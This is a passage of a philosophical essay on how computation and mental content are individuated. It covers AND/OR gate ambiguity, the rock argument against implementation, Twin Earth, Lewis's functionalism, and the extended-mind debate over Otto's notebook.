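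### One device, two computations

An internal description is enough to distinguish Block's machine from a person, but it can leave open what even a very simple mechanism computes. An AND gate takes two inputs, each 1 or 0, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. An electronic device might output 5 volts when both its inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

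| Input a | Input b | Output | If 5 V means 1 | If 5 V means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 1 = 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 0 OR 1 = 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1 AND 1 = 1 | 0 OR 0 = 0 |

Measuring every voltage would give no reason to prefer either reading. The device's surroundings may help to decide between them. In a bank vault, each input might rise to 5 volts when a manager turns a key, and an output of 5 volts might open the door. The door then opens if the first manager *and* the second have turned their keys. In a warehouse, each input might fall to 0 volts when a detector senses smoke, and an output of 0 volts might turn on the sprinklers. The sprinklers then come on if there is smoke in the first room *or* the second.

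Mark Sprevak used the device to argue that what a system computes depends on what its states represent, as Dewhurst (2016) reports in *Individuation Without Representation*. Oron Shagrir had already reached a similar conclusion in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), using a case that involves more than swapping 1s and 0s. He describes two gates that receive the same two inputs and distinguish three voltage levels: low (under 2.5 volts), middling (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Both gates give a low output when both inputs are low. The first gate gives a high output only if both inputs are high, and the second only if exactly one is. In all other cases the output is middling.

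If we count high as 1 and everything else as 0, the two outputs are the digits of a binary sum. Two 1s give 10, which is binary for two, so the device adds. If we count only low as 0 and everything else as 1, both gates compute OR and the device doesn't add at all. Both descriptions are true of it. (Saul Kripke asked a related question about people, namely what makes it true that someone who says "plus" means addition.)

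Shagrir thinks that psychologists face the same choice. He borrows an example from Martin Davies, in which part of the human visual system works out depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. A physically identical part of some remote creature's auditory system works out a property of sounds. Shagrir supposes that the two tasks depend on different groupings of the part's physical states. Psychologists would describe each part by the grouping its own task depends on and ignore the rest. He argues that they have to, because two people's visual systems probably differ in which irrelevant groupings they satisfy, and a theory that counted all of these could not generalise from one person to the other.

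Since the visual part and the auditory part are physically identical, nothing inside them can determine the grouping. Shagrir concludes, by elimination, that content determines it. Suppose a neuron fires at 0 to 5 millivolts in response to something green and at 5 to 10 in response to something red. Then the boundary between the two groups should be at 5 millivolts. It should stay there if the neuron responded to round and rectangular things instead, because on Shagrir's view only formal facts matter, such as which objects belong together in a class.

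Dewhurst replies that a device's physical structure is enough to determine what it computes. We can tell the device in the table from its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts, without deciding which of them is the AND gate. Likewise, a complete description of Shagrir's gates includes three kinds of input, and Dewhurst thinks this description covers everything about what they compute. He agrees that the logical operation they perform depends on interpretation, but treats that as a further question.

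On this view, an adder whose gates distinguish three levels of voltage would not perform the same computation as one whose gates distinguish two. Taken to the extreme, this view implies that no two physical devices ever perform the same computation. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and suggests, following Gualtiero Piccinini, that experts in the relevant science may have to say which physical differences count.

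Some positions fall in between. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, also identifies computations by how a mechanism functions, without reference to meaning. But according to Dewhurst, he accepts that Shagrir's device performs several computations and holds that context determines which of them explains most. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* instead identifies computations by what a device is for, including its effects on things some distance away.

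Frances Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, objects that the facts about a device's surroundings are causal facts, not facts about what represents what. This seems right about the vault and the warehouse, since we can describe the keys, the smoke and the sprinklers without saying that any voltage represents anything. The objection also reveals a weak step in Shagrir's elimination, where he shows that something outside the system might be needed to select a grouping and then identifies it with content.

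Part of the dispute is about the word "computation". Shagrir and Dewhurst agree on all the voltages in the device in the table, and that these don't determine whether it computes AND or OR. Without using the word, they could still disagree about the substantive question of whether a science of the mind needs descriptions that apply to physically different brains. On both views, the mechanism alone doesn't reveal what its states stand for.

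The views do differ on where content can come from. A theorist who hopes to use the computations in people's brains to explain what they think about can't also use what they think about to say which computations those are. Dewhurst's view avoids this circle, but Shagrir's can avoid it only if content has another source, such as the causal links between the neuron and green things.

### Does a rock compute everything?

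The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that physical facts do far less than this to settle which computations a system performs. Putnam offered a proof, which Chalmers (1996) examines in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

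Radiation from its surroundings constantly affects any ordinary object, such as a rock, so the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. For the period from 12:00 to 12:07, we can define state A as being in any of the total states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and state B as being in any of those from the second, fourth or sixth. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton should. The same method works for any other sequence.

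Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He said some pattern of molecule movements in it had the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program, so the wall was running WordStar. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He meant that computational descriptions depend on an observer who applies them.

If Putnam is right, anyone who thinks that running a certain program is enough for having a mind must accept that rocks have minds. The internal description also wouldn't help us tell one mind from another, since every program would be running everywhere.

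Chalmers replies that Putnam's rock matches only the record of a single run. To implement an automaton in which B follows A, a system must go into a state that counts as B whenever it is in one that counts as A, however it got there. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different, it might have gone from A into a state that counts as neither. The automaton's rules may also cover states that don't come up in this run. If they say that D follows C, the system must be one that would go into D if it were ever in C, but nothing in the rock corresponds to C. The rock is similar to a videotape of someone's life, which goes through the right sequence of events but could not have responded if things had gone differently.

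Chalmers then found a way to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, the ticks of the clock stand for the states in one run of the automaton. If that run leaves out some states, ticks with the dial at 2 can stand for a run that starts from one of them, and so on until every state is represented. The rock then satisfies all the conditions, including those about what would have happened. Chalmers accepted this and concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

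Adding inputs helps less than one might expect. Suppose a system has a dial and a memory that enters a different state for each possible series of inputs. Each memory state can then stand for whatever state an automaton would have reached after those inputs, so the system implements every automaton whose outputs match its own. For example, suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If we add a dial and such a memory to the first machine, it counts as implementing the second. By this standard, Block's table might count as running the same program as a thinker.

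Chalmers's solution also requires the parts of the system to match. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each overall state is a list of values, and rules determine how each value depends on the previous values and the inputs. A system implements the automaton only if each item on the list corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions would affect one another as the rules require in every combination, including combinations that never occur.

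Few systems can meet this condition by luck. A list of 1,000 items with ten possible values each has 10^1000 overall states, and each must lead to the right one of those 10^1000 states. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would do this at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

A contrived system could still pass if each of its parts stored the previous state of every part. Even with three parts, it would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Chalmers thought such a system shouldn't count as an implementation even if it could exist, but he didn't know exactly what condition to add.

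Chalmers's reply refutes the claim that everything computes everything. It does not rule out the weaker claim that one system can compute several things at once, which Shagrir (2012) defends in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. Chalmers accepts this weaker claim, and he would expect a future computer that ran two sufficiently complex programs at once to have two minds.

The reply gives functionalists the objective answer they need about whether a system has a certain causal structure. But it does not establish what any state is about, and Chalmers did not intend it to. He leaves content out of his definition because he thinks people understand it too poorly to build a theory of computation on it. On the basic definition, the device in the table implements both an AND gate and an OR gate, since the voltages can be mapped onto 1s and 0s either way. The structure of a brain is much more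 constrained, but a description of it still lists parts and their effects on one another, without mentioning things outside the brain, such as rain.

Searle draws a stronger conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, where he argues that no program is sufficient for a mind, because programs are purely formal while minds have content. Chalmers thinks causal structure does settle most mental properties. His exceptions are knowledge, since a person can't know something false, and beliefs whose content depends partly on the believer's surroundings.

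### Twin Earth

One might hope that a rich enough structure would fit only one sensible interpretation. Putnam had already described a case in which no amount of inner structure would help. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, there is a planet called Twin Earth where the liquid that people call "water" is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ. It looks and tastes the same, and everyone on Earth has a double there who is exactly like them inside. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the doubles can't really be exact. One could avoid this by choosing a metal that neither body contains.)

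Suppose the woman with the umbrella and her double each look at a puddle and say, "That's water." Neither knows any chemistry. According to Putnam, the woman's word refers to H2O and her double's refers to XYZ, because each uses it for the kind of liquid found on her own planet. They mean different things even though they are the same inside.

Putnam's claim was about the meanings of words, but many philosophers accept a similar claim about thoughts. Suppose someone moves the woman to Twin Earth in her sleep. When she wakes up, looks at a puddle of XYZ and thinks "that's water", she is wrong. Her double looks at the same puddle, has a thought she would put in the same words, and is right. Since one thought is true of the puddle and the other is false, it seems they can't have the same content.

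This view is content externalism, which Egan's *Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content* defines as the view that a person's intrinsic physical states do not fix the contents of her mind, which depend partly on her physical or social environment. For an externalist, even a complete internal description underdetermines what someone is thinking about, but it doesn't follow that what she is thinking about is indeterminate. The chemistry of the liquid around the woman is a hidden fact, and her mistake about the puddle is a reason to think it matters. Externalism about content is also compatible with the view that computation is internal. As *Miscomputing Individualistically* points out, causal connections to water could affect what we think without affecting the computational structure underlying our thoughts.

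Those who believe that content depends only on what is inside a person reply that the woman and her double share a narrower content. Both think, roughly, that the puddle contains the clear liquid that people around here drink and that falls as rain. "Around here" refers to a different planet for each of them, just as "I" refers to a different person when each thinks "I'm hungry". That would explain how one can be right and the other wrong. *Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content* notes that people generally assume that a mental state has its content essentially, so that a belief with a different content would be a different belief. On that assumption, the woman and her double can have the same beliefs only if those beliefs have a content in common.

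This reply has some merit. Both women take their umbrellas when the sky is grey, and it would be odd if their reasons had nothing in common. But it is hard to say what content they share. "Liquid" and "drink" may depend on a speaker's surroundings just as "water" does. If we remove everything that depends on surroundings, what remains may not be true or false until we specify a planet, unlike belief content as most people understand it.

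Fodor argues that psychologists should ignore the environment altogether in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which appears in Haugeland's anthology *Mind Design*. He starts from the theory that thinking consists of computations on inner representations. A computation can depend only on a representation's form, which Fodor compares to its shape, and not on whether it is true or what it refers to. If the senses are like devices that write symbols on a computer's tape, only the shapes of those symbols can affect what happens next. The computation would be the same if a demon typed the same symbols to deceive the machine.

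Fodor's example is a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd. It answers questions in English about a set of blocks, plans how to rearrange them, and reports what it has done. The blocks don't exist, but Winograd arranged the computer's memory to be as it would be if there were blocks to perceive and move. Fodor says that "all its beliefs are false", and that this makes no difference to the machine.

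On this view, then, a psychologist who wants to explain how thoughts cause behaviour should count Macbeth as being in the same state whether he sees a dagger or hallucinates one. The woman and her double would likewise be in the same state, whatever is in the puddle. Fodor accepted that this excludes a good deal from psychology, including any psychology of knowing or seeing as such, because nobody can know what is false or see what isn't there.

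The argument gives a good reason to think that the difference between H2O and XYZ does not by itself affect what happens next in either woman's head, but this does not show that the two women are thinking the same thing. Fodor also held that two thoughts can differ in content only if their representations differ in form. The women's representations have the same form, so if externalists are right about water, his principle is true only of narrow content.

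Fodor later changed his mind about content. According to Shagrir, by 1994 Fodor thought the content that matters in psychology is broad, meaning that it depends on the environment, though he still denied that this content affects which computations the mind performs.

How much the difference matters also depends on what an observer wants to know. What the woman shares with her double may be enough to predict when she will put up her umbrella, but finding out whether she is right about the puddle also requires knowing which planet she comes from.

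## Does functionalism tell us which states count as beliefs?

A complete description of the woman with the umbrella would include all the causes and effects that functionalists think make one of her states a belief. But it would describe them as neurons firing and muscles contracting, without using the word "belief". A functionalist therefore needs a way to get from the causal description to the claim that she has a belief.

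In 1972, David Lewis set out a method that begins with a theory of how mental states affect one another and how they relate to a person's surroundings and behaviour. A miniature theory of the woman might have three clauses: light from dark clouds typically causes her to believe it will rain; getting soaked typically causes her to want to stay dry; and if she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, she typically takes an umbrella.

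The next step is to replace the mental terms with variables. The theory then becomes the claim that there are two states, x and y, such that light from dark clouds typically puts her in x, a soaking typically puts her in y, and being in both typically causes her to take an umbrella. If the original theory is T(b, d), with b for the belief and d for the desire, the new one is ∃x∃y T(x, y), where ∃ means "there is". This is called a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

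Finally, we look for whatever fills the roles. If exactly one pair of states in the woman, x and y, has these causes and effects, then x is her belief and y is her desire. The method defines both at once, so it avoids Chisholm's objection.

A realistic theory would have many more clauses, and some of them would be false. Lewis therefore suggested that the states need to satisfy only most of the clauses. If there were just three, a pair of states would qualify by satisfying any two of them. He did not say how many clauses out of a hundred would be enough.

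Functionalists also disagree about what the belief is, once we have found something that fills its role. Milojević (2013), in *Functionally Extended Cognition*, distinguishes filler functionalists, such as the early Lewis, from role functionalists. Filler functionalists identify the belief with the particular state that fills the role, which in humans is presumably a state of the brain. Role functionalists identify it with the property of having some state or other that fills the role, so a Martian made of silicon could share it. (Lewis's answer to the Martian was that the same role can have one filler in humans and another in Martians.)

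### Common sense or science

The method's results depend on which psychological theory it starts from. Common-sense functionalists use the theory that people rely on to understand one another. Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell defend this choice, as Wadham explains in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*. If Jones is crouching in a river and sieving mud, we can explain this by saying he believes there is gold in the river and wants to find it. The explanation is powerful, but it makes no claim about what goes on in Jones's head, so future brain research is unlikely to refute it.

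Psychofunctionalists take the roles that define mental states from the best scientific theories of behaviour, so these roles can include effects that were unknown before psychologists did experiments. Scientists can also separate things that common sense groups together. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, gives the example of two chemicals that feel as if they differ in temperature, but only because of how they react with human skin. Once scientists knew this, they would stop explaining the difference as they explain the difference between warm and cold water. A psychofunctionalist has to allow that research could split up "memory" or "belief" in the same way.

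### Otto's notebook

The choice between these theories matters in a famous case from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). The paper begins with three people who have to judge whether a shape on a computer screen will fit into a slot. One rotates the shape in her mind. Another can press a button that rotates it on the screen. The third, in the future, has a brain implant that rotates it as quickly as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers think the implant's work is clearly part of the third person's thinking, and they see no good reason to treat the computer's work differently.

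Real Tetris players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to put it in position. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's calculation that turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select it, and about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind.

Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases to what philosophers now call the parity principle. According to this principle, a process outside someone's head is part of her thinking if we would not hesitate to count the same process as part of her thinking inside her head.

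Clark and Chalmers then apply the idea to belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed this even before she recalled it, since people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. They argue that Otto also believed that the museum was there before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

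Someone might say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that we would then have to mention the notebook in explaining almost everything he does, which would be as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. (Defenders of embedded cognition, who treat the notebook as a tool that Otto's thinking depends on, disagree.)

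Clark and Chalmers don't think a person believes everything she could look up. They count the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs because he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant, can get at it easily, and automatically endorses what he finds. They also mention that he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past. A search engine might give the right address too, but most people don't rely on one so constantly or trust it so automatically.

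This claim concerns the vehicles of belief and differs from the externalism about content that Twin Earth supports. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down by mistake that the museum is on 51st Street. On their view, he believes that it is there, and he walks there, whereas Putnam's twins behave in the same way even though they are thinking about different things. Otto's and Twin Otto's beliefs differ in content because the ink that carries the contents is different.

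Wadham puts the distinction in terms of roles and what fills them. A functionalist who accepts externalism about content can mention distant things in the role itself, for example by requiring that water typically causes beliefs about water. The state that fills this role could still be entirely in the brain. Clark and Chalmers claim that something outside the body can be part of what fills the role. One could accept either view without the other. (Jackson and Braddon-Mitchell think that a belief's role also determines its content, but Wadham points out that the argument about Otto doesn't depend on this.)

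### How much detail

Otto's notebook differs from Inga's memory in ways that psychologists can measure. When people hear a list, they tend to remember the last items best (the recency effect). A recent encounter with a word can make related words easier to recall (an example of priming). People are better at remembering that "piano" goes with "lemon" if they make up their own link between the two (the generation effect). Once they have learned that pair, they find it harder to learn that "piano" now goes with "river", whereas Otto can write down the new pair and look it up.

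| Possible clause in the role of a stored belief | Inga's memory | Otto's notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Learning something typically produces it | Yes | Yes |
| It guides action in combination with desires | Yes | Yes |
| It is available when needed, and the person accepts it without checking | Yes | Yes |
| Items from the end of a list are easier to recover | Yes | No |
| Old pairs interfere with learning new ones | Yes | No |
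| Links that the person made up are easier to recover | Yes | Not reliably |

Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street if the role includes only the first three clauses, but not if a state must satisfy all six. Philosophers call the amount of detail in a role its grain. Those who choose a coarse role and those who choose a fine one can agree on every entry in the table, and on everything else that happens in Otto's brain and notebook, and still disagree about whether he has the belief.

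Fred Adams, Ken Aizawa and Robert Rupert favour including the finer details. As Wheeler explains in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010), Rupert argued in 2004 that cognitive scientists who describe memories by their causal roles must include the generation effect, kinds of interference, and the laws by which people learn and forget. By this standard, notebooks do not store memories, because they show these effects only by accident or not at all.

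Clark replied with a thought experiment, which Wadham describes. If we met a Martian, or an unusual human, who was just like us except for lacking the recency effect, we wouldn't say that they couldn't remember anything. Wheeler uses a similar case, in which someone's brain stores information and retrieves it when relevant, but without the generation effect. He thinks psychologists would be very interested in how she differs from others, but wouldn't conclude that she had no memory. So the effect can't be part of what makes something a memory.

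This dispute could easily end in stalemate. Mark Rowlands, whom Wheeler quotes, points out that if Rupert begs the question by assuming a fine-grained functionalism, his opponents also beg it by assuming a coarse-grained one. Wheeler hopes to resolve it with the case of the person without the generation effect. Psychologists would study her as an example of memory, which he takes to show that a general notion of memory is useful in research.

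Rupert disagrees, because scientists can find a word useful for organising their work even if the things it applies to have no deep unity. People can talk about "Bell Labs research" without supposing that everything invented at Bell Labs is of one scientific kind. He thinks memory in general is a scientific kind only if models of its different forms share significant parts and relations, so that researchers could get from one model to another by adding terms and adjusting values. He doubts that current models of human memory meet this standard. As far as he could tell, none of the hundreds of scientists at a large 2011 memory conference presented research on memory in general, though he admits this evidence is anecdotal. If Martians produced similar behaviour by very different mechanisms, he would be prepared to say they don't have memories.

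Rupert's standard seems sensible for deciding which categories belong in science, but it is less clear that it settles whether Otto has a belief about the museum. Rupert observes that hardly any research programme in cognitive science explains behaviour by the coarse-grained beliefs and desires that Clark and Chalmers discuss. If science has no use for such beliefs, psychofunctionalists have no scientific account of their role to compare with the notebook's. Science would then leave open whether either Inga or Otto has the belief, rather than showing that only Inga does.

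Common-sense functionalists have a different problem. Clark says that ordinary people have a largely implicit theory of the coarse roles of mental states. Rupert objects that there are infinitely many possible coarse roles, and that people probably pick out the ones they care about by thinking of their own case. If so, ordinary people also use human beings as the standard, without saying how closely something has to resemble them.

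Defining beliefs by fine-grained functional roles does not automatically keep them inside the head, either. Wheeler imagines a hand-held computer that runs an artificial neural network and is as closely involved in its owner's behaviour as Otto's notebook is in his. A very detailed description could specify how the network's units affect one another, and a fine-grained role based on those details could then be filled by something partly outside the body. The details in the table exclude Otto because human memory happens to have them and notebooks don't.

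### From Martians to the Mayan calendar

In 2009, Mark Sprevak argued that no choice of grain gives functionalists an acceptable result. He started from what he called the Martian intuition, that a creature with green slime instead of neurons could have a mind without matching us in the details of its psychology. Its pain might fade at a different rate, and it might learn more quickly or react more slowly. So a role that any thinker must satisfy has to be coarse enough to leave out such details.

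Suppose that a Martian stores what it learns as ink marks inside its head and consults them when it needs to. In a passage that Drayson (2010) quotes in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, Sprevak argues that if functional roles are coarse enough for this Martian to have beliefs, Otto and his notebook satisfy them too. Under the parity principle, we can't treat the two differently just because Otto's ink is outside his head, so Otto has the belief. If the argument works, functionalists have to accept that actual people's minds extend beyond the body, not merely that minds could in principle do so.

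Clark and Chalmers would welcome the conclusion so far. But Sprevak then imagines a stranger Martian, born with a program in its head for working out dates in the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future. The program is a by-product of the Martian's genes. The Martian has never used it and may not know it is there, but Sprevak thinks it would still be one of the Martian's mental processes. Suppose your computer contains the same program. You have never run it or wondered about the Mayan calendar, but if you wanted a date, you could find the program and get the answer quickly. By the parity principle, the program is already one of your mental processes. Even the most enthusiastic defenders of extended minds would reject this.

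Clark and Chalmers could reply that the program isn't a constant in your life as the notebook is in Otto's. But Sprevak argues that they can't use their conditions to exclude it, because some mental states inside the head don't meet them either. Highly creative people draw on resources they don't typically use. Your visual system has information about the position of your eyes that you can't directly access. People don't automatically endorse what they imagine. And a Martian that quickly checked each of its memories for plausibility before accepting it would still have memories. Imposing the conditions only on things outside the head would violate the parity principle.

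Functionalists could avoid the conclusion about the computer by choosing a finer grain, but then they might have to deny that Martians have minds. Sprevak concluded that something is wrong with functionalism itself. He suggested that perhaps nobody can turn our intuitions about which systems have minds into a systematic theory without damaging the concept of a mind.

### Replies to Sprevak

Wheeler thinks Sprevak misuses the Martian intuition. A creature physically different from us could plausibly have a mind, but it doesn't follow that everything in its head is mental. If the calendar program is not a mental process in your computer, then by the parity principle, moving it into a Martian's head can't make it one. Drayson agrees and adds that many processes in human brains only regulate things like breathing and digestion.

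She thinks our reaction to the Martian depends on how the program connects with the rest of the Martian's mind. If it is fully integrated, it seems to be a mental process, but then it doesn't have the same role as an isolated program on a desktop computer. If we integrated the computer with its owner just as fully, it would no longer be so absurd to count its program as one of the owner's mental processes.

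This seems to be a good answer to the calendar example, but it works by adding integration to the role, which makes the role finer-grained. Integration comes in degrees, and Otto's notebook has some of it. Wheeler acknowledges that his reply relies on an account of what makes something mental regardless of where it is, and he doesn't give one here.

Drayson also argues that Sprevak misreads Clark and Chalmers's conditions, which list ways in which Otto's notebook resembles ordinary memory for stored beliefs, not requirements for every mental process. The examples of creativity, vision and imagination are therefore irrelevant. She is right about this, but her reply does not deal with the Martian that checks its memories, because that example does involve stored belief. As she concedes, defenders of extended minds would also need to find suitable conditions for every other type of mental state.

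Wadham has an answer that also covers the forgetful and suspicious Martians. He imagines someone who insists that a drumstick is a pen. If you object that it doesn't write, this person replies that neither does a pen that has run out of ink. If you object that it doesn't look like a pen, they describe a pen that looks like something else. They may be right that no single feature is necessary for being a pen, but a drumstick still isn't one, because it lacks too many of the features at once.

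Clark defends Otto in the same way. When critics say people do not read their memories with their eyes, he and Chalmers mention the Terminator, a film robot whose memories appear to it on a display. When critics say real memories are a permanent part of a person, Clark imagines someone whose brain has detachable parts. Each imaginary creature is mostly normal otherwise, but Otto is unusual in several ways at once. Wadham thinks Sprevak makes the same mistake when he removes Clark and Chalmers's conditions one at a time to get from Otto to more absurd cases.

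Clark could say that his conditions are necessary only in combination, which would save them from Sprevak's counterexamples. But then his critics could say the same about the features that Otto lacks, and Clark's own counterexamples would fail. Wadham argues persuasively that Clark can't use this defence while denying it to his critics.

His reply also fits the theory that Clark relies on. Jackson and Braddon-Mitchell themselves compare mental states to pens. Lewis likewise allowed that someone determined always to act as if he had different mental states could still have beliefs, though he would be an unusual believer. Most beliefs respond to evidence, are not under voluntary control, and remain available to someone who loses her sight. A state could lack one of these features and still be a belief, but it would be harder to call it a belief if it lacked nearly all of them.

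Wadham thus gives a good reason to think common-sense functionalism doesn't imply that Otto has the belief, or that you can calculate the Mayan calendar. But he doesn't show that Otto lacks the belief. Jackson and Braddon-Mitchell accept that the number of features required may be vague, like Lewis's "most". We also couldn't settle the matter just by counting features, because someone could split the clause "He can find it when he needs it and accepts it without checking" in the table above into two and give Otto a better score.

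Some functionalists can reject the Martian intuition. Drayson points out that psychofunctionalists want roles that support generalisations about human psychology, and may not mind if imaginary creatures fail to satisfy them. In her view, Clark and Chalmers's rotation example is about how cognitive science should explain what people do, and doesn't depend on intuitions about Martians. The Otto example is about an everyday kind of mental state, so if Sprevak's argument works at all, it works against that example. Drayson adds that the parity principle doesn't presuppose functionalism, since it implies only that playing a certain role is normally enough to make something part of someone's thinking, while functionalists think that playing the right role is also necessary.

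Nicholas Shea tries to exclude Otto's notebook without excluding the Martians. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* distinguishes what makes something a psychological state at all from what makes it a particular type of state, such as a human belief. The role of a human belief might include relations to consciousness and deliberate judgement. Martians could have different states, related to one another in different ways. The records in Otto's notebook may lack the right relations to his other states, and they have no relations to any Martian's states, so they may be neither human nor Martian psychological states.

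Shea's distinction shows that we can use roles of different grain for different questions. A coarse role can let Martians have minds, while a finer one determines which human states are beliefs. But we still have to decide how fine the second role should be. Otto deliberately writes down what he judges to be true, and becomes conscious of it when he reads it. To exclude his notebook, the role would have to require a closer relation to consciousness or judgement than this, while still including the beliefs of people with unusual memories. The finer role also seems to have a disadvantage if we want to say that a human and a Martian looking at the same clouds believe the same thing. If "belief" refers only to a human type of state, we need a further, coarser role for what the two have in common.

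Milojević proposes that the relevant roles concern how a system processes information. In Otto's case, the relevant facts are that the information in his notebook is constantly and directly available, that he endorses it when he retrieves it, and that he consciously endorsed it before. Her proposal excludes recency effects and the calendar program. But she admits that we have no complete theory of which of these roles count, and that her own may face similar counterexamples. She concludes that the parity principle can't establish that minds extend into the world unless we add an account of which functions are cognitive.

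### What could set the grain

At one extreme, the role of the woman's belief that it will rain could include every cause and effect it has, timed to the millisecond. Then perhaps nobody else has ever believed that it will rain. At the other extreme, any state that helps a system avoid getting wet could count as this belief, including the state of a humidity sensor that closes a skylight. Functionalists would reject both roles, but functionalism alone doesn't give them grounds to, because someone who chose either role could also be a functionalist.

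Lewis's method gives some reason to prefer more detailed roles, since it looks for a unique set of states that fills them. If a role is so coarse that several of the woman's states fill it equally well, the theory needs more detail. Milojević reports that filler functionalists had this problem when they tried to single out one set of brain states. Psychological theory was not detailed enough, so they needed help from physiology. But the uniqueness requirement does not exclude Otto's notebook. Nothing in his brain stores the address, so the notebook is the only candidate even for a coarse role.

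The other constraints come from outside functionalism. The Martian intuition favours a coarse role, but a functionalist can give it up. Experiments on memory supply finer details, but we can't tell from them which details are essential to memory and which are just features of the human version. Walter (2010) argues in *Cognitive extension* that functionalism can't support the claim that minds extend into the world unless we can first say, on independent grounds, what makes a process cognitive. He thinks such an account would make functionalism superfluous to the argument. The same seems true of attempts to use functionalism to keep minds inside the head.

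There may still be a fact about what Otto believes, and something may still settle how finely to specify functional roles. Lewis held that in some cases the everyday name of a mental state is ambiguous, because ordinary usage does not select a single standard. If "belief" is ambiguous in this way, Otto has the belief in one sense and lacks it in another, and people who disagree about him may be using the word differently. Clark and Chalmers come close to accepting this, since they decline to argue about the standard use of "belief" and instead say how people *ought* to use it. They favour a category that includes Otto because they think it is more unified and more useful in explanation.

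Chalmers's test of banning the disputed word suggests that this last claim is not merely verbal. Without the word "belief", Clark and Chalmers can still maintain that a category including both Inga's memory and Otto's notebook is useful for explaining what people do, and Rupert can still deny that the category has a place in science. They disagree about which explanations are best, and a functionalist could take either side.

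## Can inference to the best explanation decide whether a notebook is part of a mind?

Clark and Chalmers, like Rupert, assume that the better explanation of Otto's behaviour also shows where his mind ends. But two conflicting accounts can sometimes explain the same facts equally well, and then how well they explain those facts can't tell us which, if either, is true.

### The form of the inference

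In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Cabrera gives an everyday example. He sees a full six-pack of beer in his refrigerator in the morning and comes home at night to find one bottle missing. He infers that his wife, the only other person who lives there, drank it. Beer-loving aliens would also explain the missing bottle, but much less well.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman named this form of reasoning in 1965. A version by William Lycan, which Cabrera quotes, has four steps:

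1. Certain facts need an explanation.
2. A hypothesis explains them.
3. No available competing hypothesis explains them as well.
4. Therefore, the hypothesis is true.

Some philosophers conclude only that the hypothesis is probably true. The third step is the important one for Otto. Harman said we must be able to reject the alternatives before drawing the conclusion, and Alexander Bird adds that the best explanation should be significantly better than its nearest rival. If Cabrera also had a houseguest who liked beer, the missing bottle alone wouldn't show who drank it.

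Philosophers usually judge an explanation by whether it is simple and precise, covers many phenomena, unifies facts that seemed unrelated, and is conservative, meaning that it fits what people already have reason to believe. Bas van Fraassen's argument from the bad lot repeats Mill's worry about hypotheses that nobody has thought of. Cabrera replies that background knowledge usually narrows the field to plausible candidates. In Otto's case, however, the problem is a plausible rival that everyone already knows about.

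### Unification against conservatism

Clark's case for extended cognition relies partly on unification. If the notebook holds one of Otto's beliefs, the same explanation covers his walk and Inga's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Extended Cognition* (2019) summarises the general argument as the claim that extended cognition would make psychological theories "more unified, elegant, and fruitful". *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* goes further and proposes using inference to the best explanation to decide which external things are parts of a mind.

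Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, began his reply by appealing to common sense. Otto can easily phone directory assistance, does so whenever he needs a number, and accepts whatever the operator tells him. If easy access, regular use and automatic trust were enough for belief, he would already have a true belief about the phone number of everyone in the directory. Clark and Chalmers could avoid this result by requiring that Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past. But Rupert thinks this condition undermines their case, because it gives special status to Otto's own consciousness and so fits better with the view that the notebook is a tool.

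Defenders of extended cognition can answer that they are proposing a scientific hypothesis, which doesn't have to respect the ordinary use of "belief". Rupert therefore also asked whether the hypothesis improves scientific explanations. He compared it with embedded cognition, the view that thinking happens inside the organism but depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on things outside it.

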